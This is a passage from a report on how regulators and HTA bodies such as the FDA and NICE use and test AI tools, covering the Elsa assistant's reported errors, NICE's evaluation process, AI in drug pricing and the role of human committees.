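Before accepting PathAI's tool, the EMA could require the company to answer questions about stage 1 fibrosis. Regulators and HTA bodies also use AI in their own work, but no outsider has the same power to question them. In 2025, the FDA gave all its staff a language-model assistant called Elsa. It has published figures on how many people use Elsa, but not on how often it is wrong. NICE tests AI tools in stages before using them to produce guidance. It has published its testing method but no results.

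### The launch of Elsa

The FDA launched Elsa on 2 June 2025, after a pilot with scientific reviewers. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, had set a deadline of 30 June. The agency described Elsa as a tool for reading, writing and summarising, and said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and choose which sites to inspect first. It could also compare drug labels, write code for databases and summarise reports of side effects to support safety assessments.

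An error would matter much more in some of these tasks than in others. A clumsy meeting summary does little harm, but if a summary of side effects leaves out two cases of liver failure, a reviewer who relies on it may miss a danger, and nothing in the summary will show that the cases are missing.

FDA staff interviewed for *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) had mixed experiences with the tool in the first few days. Two senior officials asked Elsa who ran the agency, and it named a former commissioner. The underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, had no information from after April 2024. A reviewer who uploaded documents and asked questions about them was happier with the answers. On-screen notices said that Elsa was not a "decision maker" and asked users to verify its output.

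Anthony Lee, local president of the staff union, whose chapter covers 9,000 FDA workers, said employees were asking whether the agency's AI tool, Elsa, would replace them, whether they would have to use it and what guardrails it had. "We just don't have answers to any of those questions," Lee said in Law360's *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training and Accuracy Concerns*.

### What staff alleged and how officials replied

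In July 2025 six current and former FDA officials told CNN anonymously that Elsa could be useful for meeting notes, summaries and email templates. But three current employees said it had also made up studies or misrepresented real research, and CNN's *FDA's Artificial Intelligence is Supposed to Revolutionize Drug Approvals* cites internal documents to the same effect. Staff also got wrong answers when they asked how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. In a quote from CNN's report that Futurism repeats, one employee complained of wasting "a lot of extra time just due to the heightened vigilance" that Elsa required.

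A reviewer described a similar problem in NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*. Elsa had generated fictitious FDA guidance documents convincing enough that colleagues searched for them on the agency's network. The reviewer stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies if the letters cited guidance.

Makary told CNN that he had not heard these concerns and that Elsa and its training were voluntary, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Jeremy Walsh, then the chief AI officer, accepted that Elsa could hallucinate. He said that more detailed questions would help and that staff who saw no value in the tool didn't have to use it. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, said CNN had taken information out of context and relied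 on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version.

The spokesperson's reply doesn't address the main allegation, which came from current employees. Gizmodo asked what CNN had got wrong and received no answer. About a week later, the department told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore put in guardrails, disclaimers and training. The two sides thus agree that Elsa could produce false references, but disagree about how often it did and whether staff could be relied on to notice.

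Because using Elsa is voluntary, reviewers who distrust it can keep it out of their work. This does not prevent other reviewers from trusting it too much, and they may have had no training, since that was voluntary too. Colleagues who receive their drafts may not know that Elsa helped write them.

RAPS's *FDA* (2025) reports that Walsh had made a stronger argument at a conference in June. He said that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when it works from a library of documents, because it has to cite them. He later clarified that it could hallucinate when staff used it without a library. Requiring citations makes an invented study much easier to catch, because the reader can try to open it, but it doesn't stop a model from misreading a real document. In the data extraction experiment with planted errors, a different model cited pages for passages of random text that were not there.

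Walsh also said the FDA was unlikely to send anything out without many people reviewing it first. But those people may not all check the same thing. A supervisor who gets a well-written summary from a trusted colleague will probably check its reasoning without going back to the 20-page paper it summarizes.

The staff accounts also have limits, since six people can't represent an agency of many thousands, and those who had a bad experience may have been keener to talk. On the other hand, staff can report only the errors they noticed, and they are much more likely to notice a guidance document that nobody can find than a result missing from a real study.

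### What the published figures measure

None of the FDA's announcements of Elsa and its later versions includes an error rate. Most of the available figures measure use or speed, including two from officials in spring 2026, reported in Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 staff used Elsa each week in June 2025 | Walsh, in RAPS | Use |
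| More than 70% of staff used it by December 2025 | Internal data, from the FDA | Use |
| More than 90% of FDA reviewers used AI tools by April 2026 | The health secretary, in Hogan Lovells | Use |
| The agency handled freedom of information requests about 85% more efficiently | An FDA official, in Hogan Lovells | Speed, outside drug review |
| A job that took two to three days now took six minutes | One reviewer, quoted by Makary in Al-Faruque | Speed, on one task |
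| Answers about uploaded test reports contained two minor mistakes | One reviewer, in Al-Faruque | Accuracy, on one person's documents |

High use shows that staff find the tool convenient, which they may do even if it is inaccurate. The six-minute figure doesn't seem to include checking. If the original job took two days because the reviewer had to read several hundred pages, nobody could have verified the tool's answer in six minutes.

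The reviewer who found two mistakes used the right kind of check, comparing Elsa's answers with the reports. However, the error rate can't be calculated because the number of answers checked is unknown. Two mistakes would be a poor result in ten answers but a very good one in 500.

The FDA could measure Elsa's accuracy without much difficulty. Staff could write 300 questions about unpublished files from finished reviews, using only questions whose answers they already know, and count how many Elsa gets wrong. If it got none wrong, the FDA could say with 95% confidence that the error rate for such questions was below 1%. The agency may have done something like this internally. HHS told NOTUS that Elsa's pilot had "markedly improved efficiencies", but it gave no figures, and a gain in efficiency would not show that Elsa's answers were accurate.

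### From chatbot to agents

On 1 December 2025 the FDA gave all staff access to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a task in several steps. It suggested using them to manage meetings, review products before approval, validate reviews, monitor safety after approval, and help with inspections and administration. As with Elsa, use was optional. The agency also gave staff two months to build agents and show them to colleagues in January 2026.

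Agents are harder to check than chatbots because an early mistake can affect every later step. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to assemble a safety summary, and each step is right 98% of the time. If any mistake spoils the result, about 18% of the summaries will be wrong. A reviewer who sees only the finished summary has to work out whether any step failed and, if so, which one. NICE advises companies to split the work into small tasks and check the intermediate results, and this would help here too.

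The FDA said its AI systems had built-in guidelines that included human oversight, but did not explain what the human would do. In Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2025), lawyers who advise drug companies noted that the FDA had not announced how it would validate these uses of AI. They also argued that validation would be difficult because the models don't train on companies' data. This second argument is weaker because a team can test a model on old applications without training it on them, and should keep test data out of training anyway.

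Mintz told companies to check the FDA's letters for AI-generated content that didn't fit earlier advice, and to contact the review team if they found any. This is sensible for a company but a poor safeguard for the public. A company will certainly query an invented guidance document that seems to demand another trial, but it has less reason to query a review that overlooks a side effect.

In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can also generate documents, analyse data, draw charts and search the web through a secured feature. At the same time, it merged more than 40 sources of application and submission data into a platform called HALO and began connecting Elsa to it. Before this, staff uploaded documents to each chat.

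At some point the FDA also replaced Claude with Google's Gemini as Elsa's underlying model, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). The complaints from 2025 therefore concern an earlier version of the system, and experience with that version, good or bad, is little evidence of how Elsa 4.0 performs. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to evaluate any change to a model they rely on, and replacing the whole model is among the largest changes possible.

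Connecting Elsa to the agency's files fixes one of the complaints made to NOTUS, that it couldn't access them, but it also makes missing documents harder to notice. Reviewers know which documents they upload themselves. If Elsa searches 40 merged sources and misses a relevant document, the reviewer may never learn of it, as with a study lost in AI screening. Athni warns that a mistake in retrieval or synthesis could now spread through the whole review.

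FDA officials told a legal conference in 2026 that their approach was "human in the lead" and that AI was not making regulatory decisions, according to Hogan Lovells. They did not rule out AI making such decisions in the future.

### Which government tools must pass tests

US agencies have rules for testing their own AI, but the rules apply only to uses that an agency labels "high impact". The agency must test these systems before deployment, assess and monitor their effects, train their users and, where appropriate, give people affected by a decision a human review and a chance to appeal. HHS listed nearly 450 AI uses for 2025 and labeled only two "high impact", according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. Neither was at the FDA. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave the label to 59% of its AI uses.

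HHS may have classified its AI uses correctly, even though it lists few as high impact. A use counts as high impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. HHS can reasonably argue that Elsa's summary isn't a principal basis for approving a drug if the reviewer also reads the trial report. The argument fails if the reviewer reads only the summary, but the classification depends on how officials describe the use, not on whether a busy reviewer reads the report. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that the department might be reading the definition opportunistically to avoid the safeguards.

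The FDA's draft guidance for companies is stricter on this point. The vial camera for Drug B still rates as medium risk despite its low influence, because a mistake could do serious harm. The high-impact rules would not cover a government tool with equally low influence, however serious a mistake might be.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the FDA. Its guidance also exempts companies' operational tools, and much of what staff do with Elsa is operational, although summarising side effects for a safety assessment is not.

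### Checking with fewer people

Checking AI takes time that FDA reviewers may not have. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month, Athni reports. Others took early retirement. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It had announced a recruitment drive for drug reviewers about a year earlier (Hogan Lovells, *FDA says agentic AI is used for premarket reviews*).

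GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *FDA* (2026) that even before the 2025 cuts the FDA had trouble recruiting, retaining and training staff, and that this led to deficiencies in its oversight. Meanwhile, the number of AI uses that the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, and 42% of them were fully deployed, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS*.

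Suppose ten reviewers each work 40 hours a week, including four hours checking AI outputs. If two of them leave and the workload stays the same, each of the remaining eight has 45 hours of other work a week and five hours of checking. AI would have to save each of them ten hours a week for them to do the same checks without working longer. If it saves only five, they will have to work late, let applications wait or check less, and checking less is the easiest to do without anyone noticing.

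This is why the most quoted remark from the CNN report, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", is mainly about time. How much time a check needs also depends on the task:

- **Finding a document.** The reviewer opens the link. An invented document comes to light in seconds, but a missing one doesn't.
- **Answering a factual question.** The reviewer looks up the source, if Elsa has cited one. For a count, such as the number of drugs approved for children, they may have to redo the whole search.
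- **Summarising a paper.** The reviewer can trace each statement back to a page fairly quickly. To find out whether the summary left out something important, they have to read the paper, and then they no longer need the summary.

Makary told CNN that most staff used Elsa for organising work, including finding studies and summarising meetings. Most of these uses are easy to check, which is a point in the FDA's favour. But the agency plans to go much further and use AI in reviews before approval, where checking takes a lot of work.

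The people in charge of the programme have also left. Makary resigned in May 2026, and by late July Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, had gone too, according to Bilodeau. On 8 September the FDA named Jared Seehafer its first deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence, as Reuters' *US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts* (2026) reports. (The title predates the switch to "super intelligence", which the FDA made in November.)

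Makary's successor, acting FDA commissioner Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner took over, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). Some analysts now think the FDA will almost certainly have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

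Leadership changes affect whether anyone sets an accuracy standard, pays for a test or withdraws a tool that fails it, even if they don't change how reviewers check summaries day to day. Seehafer's appointment at least gives the agency one named official responsible for technology and AI, which it lacked over the summer.

### How NICE chooses what to test

NICE has organised its work around testing. Staff there have used a triage tool to sort more than 90 possible AI applications, according to Yosef, Merchant and colleagues, in *NICE's Approach to Triaging AI Use Cases*, presented at ISPOR's November 2026 conference. The tool has four dimensions:

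- Impact is how much the application might help, for instance by saving time or improving accuracy.
- Prevalence is how often staff do the task.
- Readiness covers the maturity of the technology and the organisation's willingness to use it.
- Risk includes operational and legal risk.

An application's impact and prevalence together determine whether it has low, medium or high priority. Its readiness determines when NICE assesses it and its risk determines how, but neither can rule it out.

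An AI tool that checks the cost-effectiveness models companies submit would probably score high on impact, prevalence and risk, so NICE would give it priority and test it strictly. A tool that writes alternative titles for web pages would score low on all three, and NICE might never test it.

NICE never excludes an application for being high-risk. This makes sense as long as the tests can't affect a real decision, because NICE would learn nothing about the most consequential uses if it refused to try them. The weakness is that the priority rating depends on estimates of a tool's benefits, and the people who make those estimates may also be the ones who want the tool.

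A prioritised application first goes through a proof of concept, a small trial to see whether the idea works. NICE's stakeholders wanted these trials to "fail fast", so that staff wouldn't spend months on a bad idea. The next stage is shadow testing, in which staff run the AI tool alongside the normal process, without letting it affect the real decision, and then compare its output with what people produced.

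Proof of concept and shadow testing find different kinds of failure. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in one document out of 50. A proof of concept with 20 documents has a 67% chance of showing no such mistakes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, NICE would need about 150 documents. NICE makes around 70 recommendations a year, so shadow testing on live appraisals alone would take roughly two years. Using old appraisals would be faster, but a language model may have seen them in training, as it may have with the company submissions in NICE's pilots.

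Shadow testing also measures only the AI's performance. Staff aren't allowed to act on the output, so the test can't show whether they would rely on it too much. Before relying on a tool, NICE would need a further stage that tests whether staff working with it catch a few planted errors. The FDA asks companies to test the person and the AI together, but neither agency has published such a test of its own tools.

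### NICE's evaluation guide

*Governance and Safeguards to Evaluate Generative AI Tools at NICE*, by Sonabend-Friend, Merchant and colleagues, describes an internal guide that contains the detailed method. Testers work in a computing environment separate from NICE's live systems. They decide how to measure success before they start, and record each experiment so that others can repeat it. They use separate data to develop and evaluate each tool.

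Keeping test data separate from the data used to improve a tool matters a great deal for language models, because testers usually improve them by rewording the prompt. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 50 documents, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 90% on average, by chance. The testers will choose that prompt and expect 90% accuracy, but it will be right about 80% of the time on new documents. Testing the chosen prompt on a second set of documents would reveal this.

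However, it would do so only once, because if testers see a disappointing score, change the prompt and use the second set again, that set gradually becomes part of development too. After an outside partner reviewed the guide, NICE added that testers should consider a holdout dataset, meaning data kept aside for later checks. It also added more detail on who is responsible and accountable. "Consider" is rather weak wording, given how easily testers can use up test data without noticing.

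As another safeguard, analysts can change only predefined settings. This may frustrate analysts who are good at writing prompts, but it means they use the tool that NICE tested.

The first tests concern "Committee Discussion and Interpretation of the Evidence". NICE's guideline reviews contain a section with almost exactly that name, so the tool presumably helps to draft the record of a committee's discussion rather than taking part in it. This is still a sensitive place to begin, because a language model asked to explain why a committee distrusted a trial may supply a good reason that no member gave. Committee members could catch this, but after several weeks a sensible reason might seem familiar even if nobody had given it. The safest check would be to compare each reason with a recording or with notes taken during the meeting.

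NICE has not reported the results of these tests. Yosef and colleagues give the number of applications triaged, and Sonabend-Friend and colleagues say several are going through the guide. Neither team reports accuracy, time saved or the number of tools that failed. The number of failures would be particularly useful, because people would have reason to doubt a "fail fast" process that never rejected anything.

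NICE and the FDA also differ less than they first appear to. NICE says in its 2026/27 delivery plan that it will give all staff access to generative AI tools and core training. A NICE employee who pastes a paper into a general chatbot could get the same kind of bad summary as an FDA reviewer, even if NICE has carefully evaluated a different tool. NICE does have internal policies on safe use, and its training is at least meant for everyone.

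### Speed targets and careful checking

NICE aims to halve the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030. The directorate that produces guidance on health technologies such as devices and diagnostics will try the new way of working first.

Suppose a piece of guidance takes 1,000 hours of staff time, and AI could help with 700 of them. The other 300 go on meetings, consultation and other work that AI wouldn't reduce. To reach its target of 500 hours, NICE would have to cut the 700 to 200, including all checking and correcting. If checking takes 40% as long as doing the work by hand, it uses 280 hours and the total is 580. That would be a very good result, but still 80 hours over the target. The easiest way for a manager to save those 80 hours would be to reduce the time spent on checking.

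NICE says it will phase in AI tools through the year, moving each from scanning and assessment to a pilot before any wider use, to "balance controlled adoption with maintaining pace". It also expects much of the gain to come from reorganising its content into reusable, machine-readable pieces. This is reasonable, because a paragraph that staff have already checked and can reuse in five pieces of guidance saves time without any loss of care. But NICE doesn't say how much of the saving it expects from reuse and how much from AI, or how many hours a piece of guidance takes today.

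The target also covers only staff time. External assessment groups and committee members aren't NICE staff, so any extra hours they spent finding mistakes in a hurried draft probably wouldn't be counted.

The FDA has no single target like this, but its leaders have repeatedly promised speed. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that the department was already using AI to "increase the speed of drug approvals". Makary argued that removing tedious work lets scientists spend more time on science. Some critics of the launch agree with the aim. Robert Califf, Makary's predecessor, told NOTUS that cutting tedious tasks was a good use of AI, provided somebody evaluates it "all along the way".

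The FDA says that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation" in Elsa. Doing this for every query would require staff to read all the material Elsa processed, so the tool would save them little time. They probably verify only what looks important or doubtful. That can be a reasonable policy, but someone has to decide which outputs need a full check, and the agency has not published rules for making that decision.

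NICE has said it will report every year on measurable outcomes and performance. It could make the 2030 target much safer by publishing the hours saved alongside the hours spent checking and the number of errors found after publication. A fall in staff time with no rise in errors would be good evidence that the programme works, provided people kept looking for errors as hard as before.

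## Setting prices and recommending treatments

AI can do a lot of the preparation for a NICE committee's recommendation and for the price negotiation between a company and NHS England. It is less useful for the decisions themselves, which depend on discounts that few people know and on judgements that data can't settle.

### What AI can speed up in pricing

A company about to price a drug usually wants to know how similar drugs fared in other countries. AI can search published decisions and tabulate which patients each country covered and on what terms. *AI-Enabled Rapid Generation of Multi-Country Payer and Reimbursement Landscapes for Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes a tool that did this for several health systems, including France's and Spain's. As with literature searches, a missing decision is harder to notice than a wrong entry.

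AI can also forecast budget impact, the total extra spending if a health system adopts a drug. The example drug costs £10,000 more per patient than the old one. If 8,000 patients could take it and 30% of them do, the extra cost is £24 million. If 50% do, it is £40 million. The arithmetic is simple, so the person checking the forecast should focus on the number of patients and the share who will take the drug.

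Price scenarios show how much a company could charge under different assumptions. With the old treatment at £20,000, these are the highest costs of treatment with the new drug that would keep its ICER at each end of NICE's range:

| QALYs gained | At £25,000 per QALY | At £35,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | £27,500 | £30,500 |
| 0.4 | £30,000 | £34,000 |
| 0.5 | £32,500 | £37,500 |

A spreadsheet can produce this table without AI, but companies would like AI to forecast which row and column a committee will choose. In *Developing a Proof-of-Concept Workflow Combining AI-Driven HTA Committee Simulation*, Bhalla, Janoudi and Walzer ran price scenarios for an invented muscular atrophy treatment through simulated British, German and Canadian committees. They used the predicted objections and price expectations to write questions for real payers. Three payers and an AI platform then rated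 the questions for relevance, clarity and practicality. These ratings don't show whether the predicted prices were accurate.

Bristol Myers Squibb took part in an earlier experiment of this kind, which Reason, Klijn and colleagues report in *Can Large Language Models Simulate HTA Committee Discussions?* (2024). They gave GPT-4 Turbo a real assessment group's report on a lung cancer treatment and had it play committee members with different jobs, expertise and attitudes to the drug industry. The discussions were coherent, but the simulated members did not sustain disagreement well and drifted towards recommending the product. This is a serious flaw in a rehearsal, because a company could wrongly conclude that its price was safe. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may argue better. *Developing a Large Language Model-Based Simulation for P&T Committees* describes a similar simulation,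 built by the drug distributor Cencora, of the American committees that choose which drugs an organisation will cover.

Companies can also use AI to prepare for negotiations with payers. *Generative AI-Enabled Objection Handling to Support Payer Engagement in Adjuvant Melanoma Therapy* (2026) describes a system that anticipated payers' objections to a skin cancer treatment and drafted replies from trials, guidelines and past HTA decisions. It suggested stressing that the drug's effects were consistent across subgroups, instead of limiting treatment to patients with a particular biomarker. Someone who knows the trial has to check whether the effects were consistent, because the system was designed to answer objections, not to assess whether they were valid.

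In *AI for Pricing Reimbursement* (2025), Torres Ames, Arcà and colleagues surveyed six payers from four European countries and the United States. The payers thought AI could help with price predictions, budget impact and evidence synthesis, but saw limited use for it in negotiation decisions, where politics and local context matter. The sample is very small, and the researchers work for a consultancy that advises drug companies. Still, there is no known case of a public body letting AI set a drug's price. The January 2025 forum on AI in HTA offers no guidance on this because pricing negotiations were outside its scope, according to Trowman and colleagues.

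### What secret discounts hide

An AI system trained on public documents learns from list prices, while NICE's committees and NHS England make their decisions using discounted prices. Suppose the example drug has a list price of £40,000 and the NHS gets a confidential 25% discount. The ICER is £50,000 per QALY at the list price, but the committee approved the drug based on the discounted price, which gives an ICER of £25,000. A model trained on the public figures would treat the approval as evidence that NICE accepts £50,000 per QALY.

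Adding more decisions to the training data wouldn't fix this, because the errors aren't random. For a given benefit, a drug with a higher list price needs a bigger discount to win approval. The data would therefore pair many approvals with list prices that NICE would not have accepted.

The old drug may have a discount too. If the NHS pays £14,000 for it instead of £20,000, the new drug costs £16,000 more, and its ICER at the discounted price is £40,000. The company selling the new drug may not know that its drug is above NICE's range, because the old drug's discount belongs to a competitor.

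Public documents sometimes reveal that a company offered a discount, though knowing this is much less useful than knowing the discount's size. *Predictive Algorithms in HTA* describes models trained on British and Irish decisions. The phrases that helped to predict a recommendation included references to patient access schemes, a British form of discount.

A payer could train a model on the prices it actually pays after discounts. It would then have to keep companies from using the model, because a company could ask what price would beat a rival's and work out the rival's discount from the answer. The payer's staff could check the model's forecasts better than any outsider, but nobody else could confirm that they had done so.

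### What a committee weighs

Even if a model used every true price, the committee would still have to make a decision. Jonathan Benger, NICE's chief executive, described the main considerations to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry (*Innovation in the NHS*, 2026). For severe conditions, a committee can multiply the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7. With the higher weight, the example drug's 0.4 QALYs count as 0.68, so at the same £25,000 per QALY, the NHS could pay £17,000 extra for them instead of £10,000.

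AI can do that multiplication and help estimate how severe a condition is. But no trial can show that severe illness deserves a weight of 1.7 rather than 1.5. Surveys can show what the public prefers, but someone still has to decide whether to follow those preferences.

Fairness raises similar problems. Members of the inquiry asked Benger whether NICE should give more credit to treatments that get people back to work. Benger was uncomfortable with this because a drug could then look less worthwhile for older, retired people. If a developer told an AI system to maximise economic benefit, it would favour working-age patients in every appraisal, even if nobody intended this.

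The committee also has to consider patients who aren't part of the appraisal. Benger said that paying for the dementia drugs NICE had recently turned down would mean cutting services known to be better value. The patients who would lose those services are hard to identify in advance, and no company will argue their case.

### One set of estimates, two recommendations

NICE's appraisal of exa-cel, a one-off gene-editing treatment for severe sickle cell disease, is an example of these judgements. The disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes crises of intense pain. NICE's *Exagamglogene autotemcel for treating severe sickle cell disease* (2025) reports that the company and the assessment group disagreed about how many crises a typical patient has a year. The company counted 4.2 by including every crisis that needed hospital treatment, while the assessment group counted 2.6 by including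 only those that led to admission.

At first the committee preferred the assessment group's definition. Then patients and health professionals explained during the consultation that many people with sickle cell disease manage crises at home because they have faced stigma and discrimination in hospital. Hospital data therefore understate how often people are in pain, and the committee changed to 4.2. Checking the trial report would not have shown either number to be wrong.

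There was also a dispute about how quickly other complications build up with age. NICE's Decision Support Unit, a group of outside specialists, modelled four possibilities and preferred two that included a five-year lag. The committee thought none of the four was ideal and chose one without the lag. To allow for the effect on carers' quality of life, which the model left out, the committee accepted more uncertainty than it otherwise would have.

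Exa-cel had the potential to be cost-effective, but some of the most likely estimates were above what NICE normally accepts, even allowing for health inequalities. NICE's *Final draft guidance consultation* (2025) therefore did not recommend it for routine use. The committee did approve it for some patients aged 12 and over through managed access, in which the NHS provides a treatment while collecting more evidence about it (NICE, *Groundbreaking one-off gene therapy approved for severe sickle cell disease*).

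The same range of estimates thus led to a no for routine use and a yes for managed access. The committee was willing to take a risk that NICE could revisit, but not to make a permanent commitment on the same evidence. (NICE had rejected exa-cel altogether in draft guidance the previous March, as Euronews (2025) reports, but the company revised its analysis during the appraisal, so that reversal is a less clear example.)

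A change of policy can also reverse a recommendation. Before the higher threshold took effect, NICE (2025) told its board that it would not publish refusals of drugs that might pass under the new range. Once the range took effect, it would add £5,000 to the threshold for these drugs without further committee discussion. A drug at £33,000 per QALY could therefore go from likely refusal to possible approval with no new evidence. Benger gives the example of givinostat, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease in boys. NICE approved it at a cost per QALY near the top of the new range and very likely couldn't have recommended it under the old one.

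### Learning from old decisions

Past decisions are the obvious training data for an AI system that predicts or recommends new ones. In *Application Of Natural Language Processing To Predict Final Recommendation*, Cardoso, Machado-Rugolo and colleagues (2025) trained models on three quarters of a set of 389 reports by Brazil's HTA committee from 2012 to 2022 and tested them on the rest. This is a reasonable way to find out what was associated with past approvals. Treating the predictions as advice is risky, because they reflect what the committee valued during those years.

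NICE's new threshold would be a hard test for such a model. At the rate NICE expects, the change will have led to only two or three extra approvals by December 2026, whereas many years of decisions were made under the old range.

The threshold is a number, so a developer can easily replace it. Priorities that nobody has quantified are harder to update, such as how far to allow for the poor care that people with sickle cell disease have received. If earlier committees gave little weight to inequality, a model trained on their decisions may predict that the next treatment like exa-cel will be rejected. A company that believed the forecast might not launch the treatment in England. The committee would then make no new decision that could show the forecast was wrong, and the old priority would remain in place without anyone having defended it.

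Developers can reduce the problem by testing a model only on decisions made after its training data end, and by checking its errors separately for the conditions and patient groups where policy has changed. Those groups will often be small, so people would need to read individual cases as well as check the average score.

### AI in the committee room

At NICE's conference in March 2025, Pall Jonsson, its programme director for data, said NICE was unlikely ever to have "artificial intelligence committees". But he thought AI could be "present in the deliberation", according to Citeline's *AI Could Be Used 'In The Deliberation' Of HTA Reviews In England* (2025). The idea is that committee members could ask how a result would change for different patients or in a different scenario and get an answer immediately, instead of waiting up to six months.

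Using AI to run analyses during meetings could have helped the committee that assessed exa-cel. The committee met at least three times, and specialists prepared new analyses between meetings. If AI had run the four complication scenarios during a meeting, members could have asked for a fifth.

The weakness is that nobody would have checked the fifth. When a number is first shown during a discussion, the assessment group has not reviewed it and the company has not replied to it, and members may find it hard to disregard if it later turns out to be wrong. It would be safer to limit live use to changing inputs in a model that the assessment group has already tested. The group could then verify any result that affected the recommendation before NICE published its guidance.

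NICE has since been more cautious. *The Future of AI-Enabled Health Technology Assessment* (2026), by Merchant, Yosef and colleagues, including Jonsson, looks five years ahead. The people NICE consulted saw promise in AI that reasons about evidence, mainly for preparing submissions. One suggestion was to have several AI personas examine the evidence from clinical and patient perspectives. They were more cautious about using such AI to assess evidence, which they saw as a support for human judgement that isn't ready for routine use. NICE's plan for 2026/27 doesn't give AI a role in committee decisions.

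Personas warrant caution. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the profiles of Korean citizens and had them debate environmental and birth-rate policies in groups of six. Over three rounds, between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. The researchers then repeated the exercise with each agent seeing only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six language models tested, the groups ended up in nearly the same place, so much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on hearing other agents' arguments.

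The personas also represented the public poorly. Before any debate, their answers differed from those in national surveys by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. When the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the personas matched that direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons. The topics were not medical, but companies use much the same method to simulate HTA committees. Jang and colleagues think such debates are better for bringing out arguments than for representing people.

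That seems a sensible limit for HTA too. In the exa-cel appraisal, a patient expert asked whether the trial had recorded the time between each quality-of-life questionnaire and the person's last crisis, but it had not. An AI persona might well have come up with that question, which would have been useful. However, another patient told the committee that they realised only after a transplant how much the disease had weighed on every decision, and a persona has no such experience to report.

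### Whose oversight

HTAi, the international society that held the January 2025 forum, has an interest group for patient and citizen involvement. Pearce and Silva (2026) give the group's response to the forum in *Generative artificial intelligence in health technology assessment*. They welcome the principle that AI should support human decisions but find it insufficient, and ask "which humans are involved, and in what capacity". If only analysts and committee members check AI outputs, patients may lose influence even though people remain in charge.

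Their example is a tool that summarises patients' submissions. It could change how the committee understands patients' lives, though an HTA body might rate it as low risk because it isn't part of the cost-effectiveness model. If 200 people responded to a consultation like the one on exa-cel, and six explained that they avoid hospital because of how staff have treated them, a summary of the most common themes could easily leave those six out. With such a summary, the exa-cel committee might have kept the figure of 2.6 crises a year.

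Pearce and Silva think AI could help HTA bodies analyse patients' accounts more consistently, provided there are privacy safeguards and clear rules on who controls the data. They want patients and citizens to help govern AI from the start, including by discussing which uses are acceptable and how much risk to tolerate. They also want people to know who is accountable and how to raise a concern, and they warn against giving up deliberation for the sake of efficiency.

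Pearce and Silva deliberately don't prescribe solutions in this position paper, so they leave open how much power patients should have. They want more than a panel that HTA bodies consult after choosing a tool, but they don't say whether patients should be able to veto a tool. For summaries, a modest first step would be to let patient groups compare the AI's version with what they wrote, much as companies already check assessment reports for factual errors.

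### Consistency, speed and the right to reasons

One argument for giving AI a larger role is that committees may treat similar drugs differently. Holmes, in *Can MCDA Informed AI Improve Consistency in HTA Decisions* (2026), used software to weigh criteria including equity, uncertainty and health need, and combined the result with published cost-effectiveness figures. The tool's recommendations generally matched NICE's. Where they differed, the public reports didn't explain why, and changing the weights made little difference. Holmes concludes that committees don't value factors beyond cost-effectiveness consistently, and proposes transparent weights set with public input.

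The evidence for inconsistency is weaker than it looks. Benger says NICE approves just over 90% of the medicines it appraises, so a tool that approved everything would also generally match its decisions. Holmes used public figures, so some of the mismatches could reflect secret discounts, which would make a consistent decision look odd from outside.

Holmes is right that people should be able to see how much equity or severity counted. Published weights would help, but they can't cover everything a committee may hear. Before the consultation on exa-cel, nobody would have thought to set a weight for patients' reluctance to go to hospital. AI might do more for consistency by finding past appraisals that resemble the current one. The committee could then follow them or explain why this case is different.

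Speed is a good reason to use AI before the committee meets, but replacing the committee would save little time because its discussion is a small part of an appraisal. Most of the time goes on preparing evidence, scrutinising it and consulting on drafts. NICE expects to bring approvals forward by three to six months by working in parallel with the MHRA, and this doesn't require AI to make any decisions.

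The main argument for a human committee is that people who disagree with its decisions can contest them. NICE responds to every consultation comment, and an appeal can challenge how it applied its methods. Such rights can change a committee's advice. In February 2026, the expert committee of Canada's Drug Agency advised against paying for the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab. After the company asked it to reconsider, the committee looked at 48-month data and heard from clinicians and patients. By July it had issued a draft recommendation in favour of paying for the drug, with conditions, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Canada's Drug Agency revises draft recommendation on lecanemab, issuing positive reimbursement recommendation* (2026).

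An AI system could also update its answer when given new data, and much faster than a committee. But people need to know what a decision was based on to challenge it, and a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Human committees aren't fully open either, since confidential prices keep part of their reasoning from the public, but people can question their members, who have to defend their reasons to colleagues and, in an appeal, to the people affected.

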